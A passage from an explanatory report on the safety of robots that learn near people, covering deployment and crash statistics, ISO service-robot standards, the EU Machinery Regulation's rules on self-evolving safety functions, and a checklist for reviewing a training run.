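- A shield that depends on cameras keeps only part of it. The new policy may hold the arm between the camera and a child, and the detector then fails although nobody has changed it.

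Anyone who retrains the detector itself has to start its tests again.

### What deployments show so far

Robots that rely on human help already work outside laboratories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimates that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation says that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation, and it lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. Sales of transport and logistics robots, a category that includes delivery, reached 117,500 units.

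A teleoperated robot doesn't necessarily learn from takeovers. To demonstrate that it does, a company would have to show that it stores the operator's actions, trains a policy on them and sends the trained policy back to the robots. The fleet papers describe all three steps, but for robots in workplaces the researchers had set up. Tau trains later models on recordings of its piloted cleaning visits, but that doesn't mean that a robot changes its behaviour while it is in the house. A delivery company with remote operators may be training a policy on their takeovers, or the operators may only be getting stuck robots moving again.

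The public evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. Calculating a rate from Tau's untidy cleaning visit or the humanoid's kick at a demonstration would require knowing how many hours such robots have spent near people, which sales figures don't show. The available figures therefore don't show whether it is safe or dangerous for home robots to learn on the job.

Road vehicles have better records. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Calculating a crash rate from these reports also requires the distance driven, and the reports don't show whether anyone later trained the software on the driver's takeovers. US roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Injuries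 are more frequent, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles.

Robotaxi trials with a safety monitor in the car, such as the one Tesla started in Austin in June 2025, test the software and the monitor together. Collisions that the monitor prevents don't appear in the crash record, so a good record is a reason to keep the monitor. Judging whether the software is safe alone requires knowing what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. Interventions censor that information, as takeovers do in a kitchen.

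### Standards for robots outside factories

ISO 13482 is the closest match for a robot that serves people in homes, shops or hotels, although ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the principles of ISO 10218 can be useful outside industry. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers "personal care robots", according to DIN's *Robotics*. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial use, and bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It excludes industrial and medical robots.

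The final draft of the revised ISO 13482 entered formal approval in July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. A reviewer should therefore check which edition a manufacturer means when it says a robot meets the standard.

According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, the 2024 draft contains no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic or carry people, so a delivery robot needs other rules for crossing a street. The draft also has a gap for robots that have to balance. ISO's separate project for them, ISO 25785-1, concerns industrial mobile robots, so a humanoid in a kitchen would fall outside its scope too.

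### The European rules on self-evolving safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's summary. These include machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, meaning functions that protect people from a risk. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved for the work.

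The learned part of a robot belongs to this category only if it performs a safety function. If a conventional scanner and a fixed controller stop the kitchen arm when somebody comes close, the arm's learned policy can evolve every night without belonging to the category. If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that goes on learning to recognise people, a notified body must assess that network. According to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers of products on a second list, which includes conventional devices for detecting people, can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

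This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function fixed and let only the policy learn, which the statistics also support. However, when the learned safety function is embedded in a machine, only the embedded system needs the notified body's assessment, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It is up to the manufacturer to check whether the policy's most recently learned behaviour can cause the person detector to fail.

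Several general requirements in the European Union's regulation fit a learning robot closely:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and the text explicitly includes the learning phase.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
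- The risk assessment has to cover hazards that are foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- A machine may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.
- The design should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is an apt description of watching a robot that almost never fails.

The manufacturer must also enable logging of safety-related decisions in software-based safety systems and keep these data for a year. Logs of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years. These records serve only to prove conformity when a national authority gives reasons for requesting them, and this provision gives an injured guest no right to them.

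The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) describes the resulting dispute over whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those whose training has ended. On the wider reading, a frozen neural network that detects people would also need a notified body. The European Commission is preparing guidance that could settle this, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had still not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions on 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the rules take effect.

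Some learning robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, motor vehicles covered by their own rules, and household appliances that fall under EU legislation on electrical or radio equipment. The laboratory exclusion does not cover a robot working in a customer's kitchen. It is not clear whether a cleaning humanoid with Wi-Fi is a household appliance, and the answer could decide whether any of these requirements apply to it. A company that builds robots and uses them itself counts as a manufacturer, even if it never sells one.

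In a separate change in July 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which the text in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* cites by number.

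Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call this a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would help the driver or a safety representative work out why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) argues in effect that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, and that the existing health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. The dates partly support EUROGIP's position, since the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in regulated products also start on 2 August 2028. But Ståhl and Romani are right to worry about records, because reviewers of learning robots most need incident reports, and the machinery rules that should require them for AI systems do not yet exist.

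### A checklist for reviewing a training run

A reviewer who has to approve or refuse a proposed training run near people could ask for written answers to these questions:

1. Who could come within reach, including children, visitors and the person who resets the scene? Could the robot do this part of its practice when nobody is there?
2. What are the highest speed, force and energy the robot can produce if the policy gives the worst possible command? Who measured them, and with what load in the gripper?
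3. Which protections depend on detecting a person? What is the longest detection gap in the tests, and what does the robot do during one?
4. Can any update, operator or training program change the safety limits? The answer should be no.
5. Does the stop function work on the robot itself when the network fails? For a robot that balances, where does it end up after a stop?
6. What happens after a call for help or a fault? The robot should stay still until someone outside its reach restarts it.
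7. How many robots does each operator watch, for how long, and how do the engineers measure the share of dangers that the operator notices?
8. What exactly counts as a near miss, and who reviews episodes in which nobody took over?
9. How many encounters with people or dummies has this version completed, how varied were they, and what risk does 3/n still allow?
10. Which tests does the team repeat after each update, and which older results does it still rely on? Can it show that the parts behind those results are unchanged?
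11. What failure data does the method need, and how will the team get them without letting a dangerous movement continue towards a person?
12. Which edition of which standard applies, does any learned component perform a safety function, and has a notified body assessed it where the law requires that?
13. Which measured event stops the whole run, and who has the authority to restart it?

The reviewer should ask questions 2, 4 and 5 first. If the worst command can seriously injure someone and nothing outside the policy prevents it, the reviewer should refuse the run, because no practical number of clean trials can make up for that risk.
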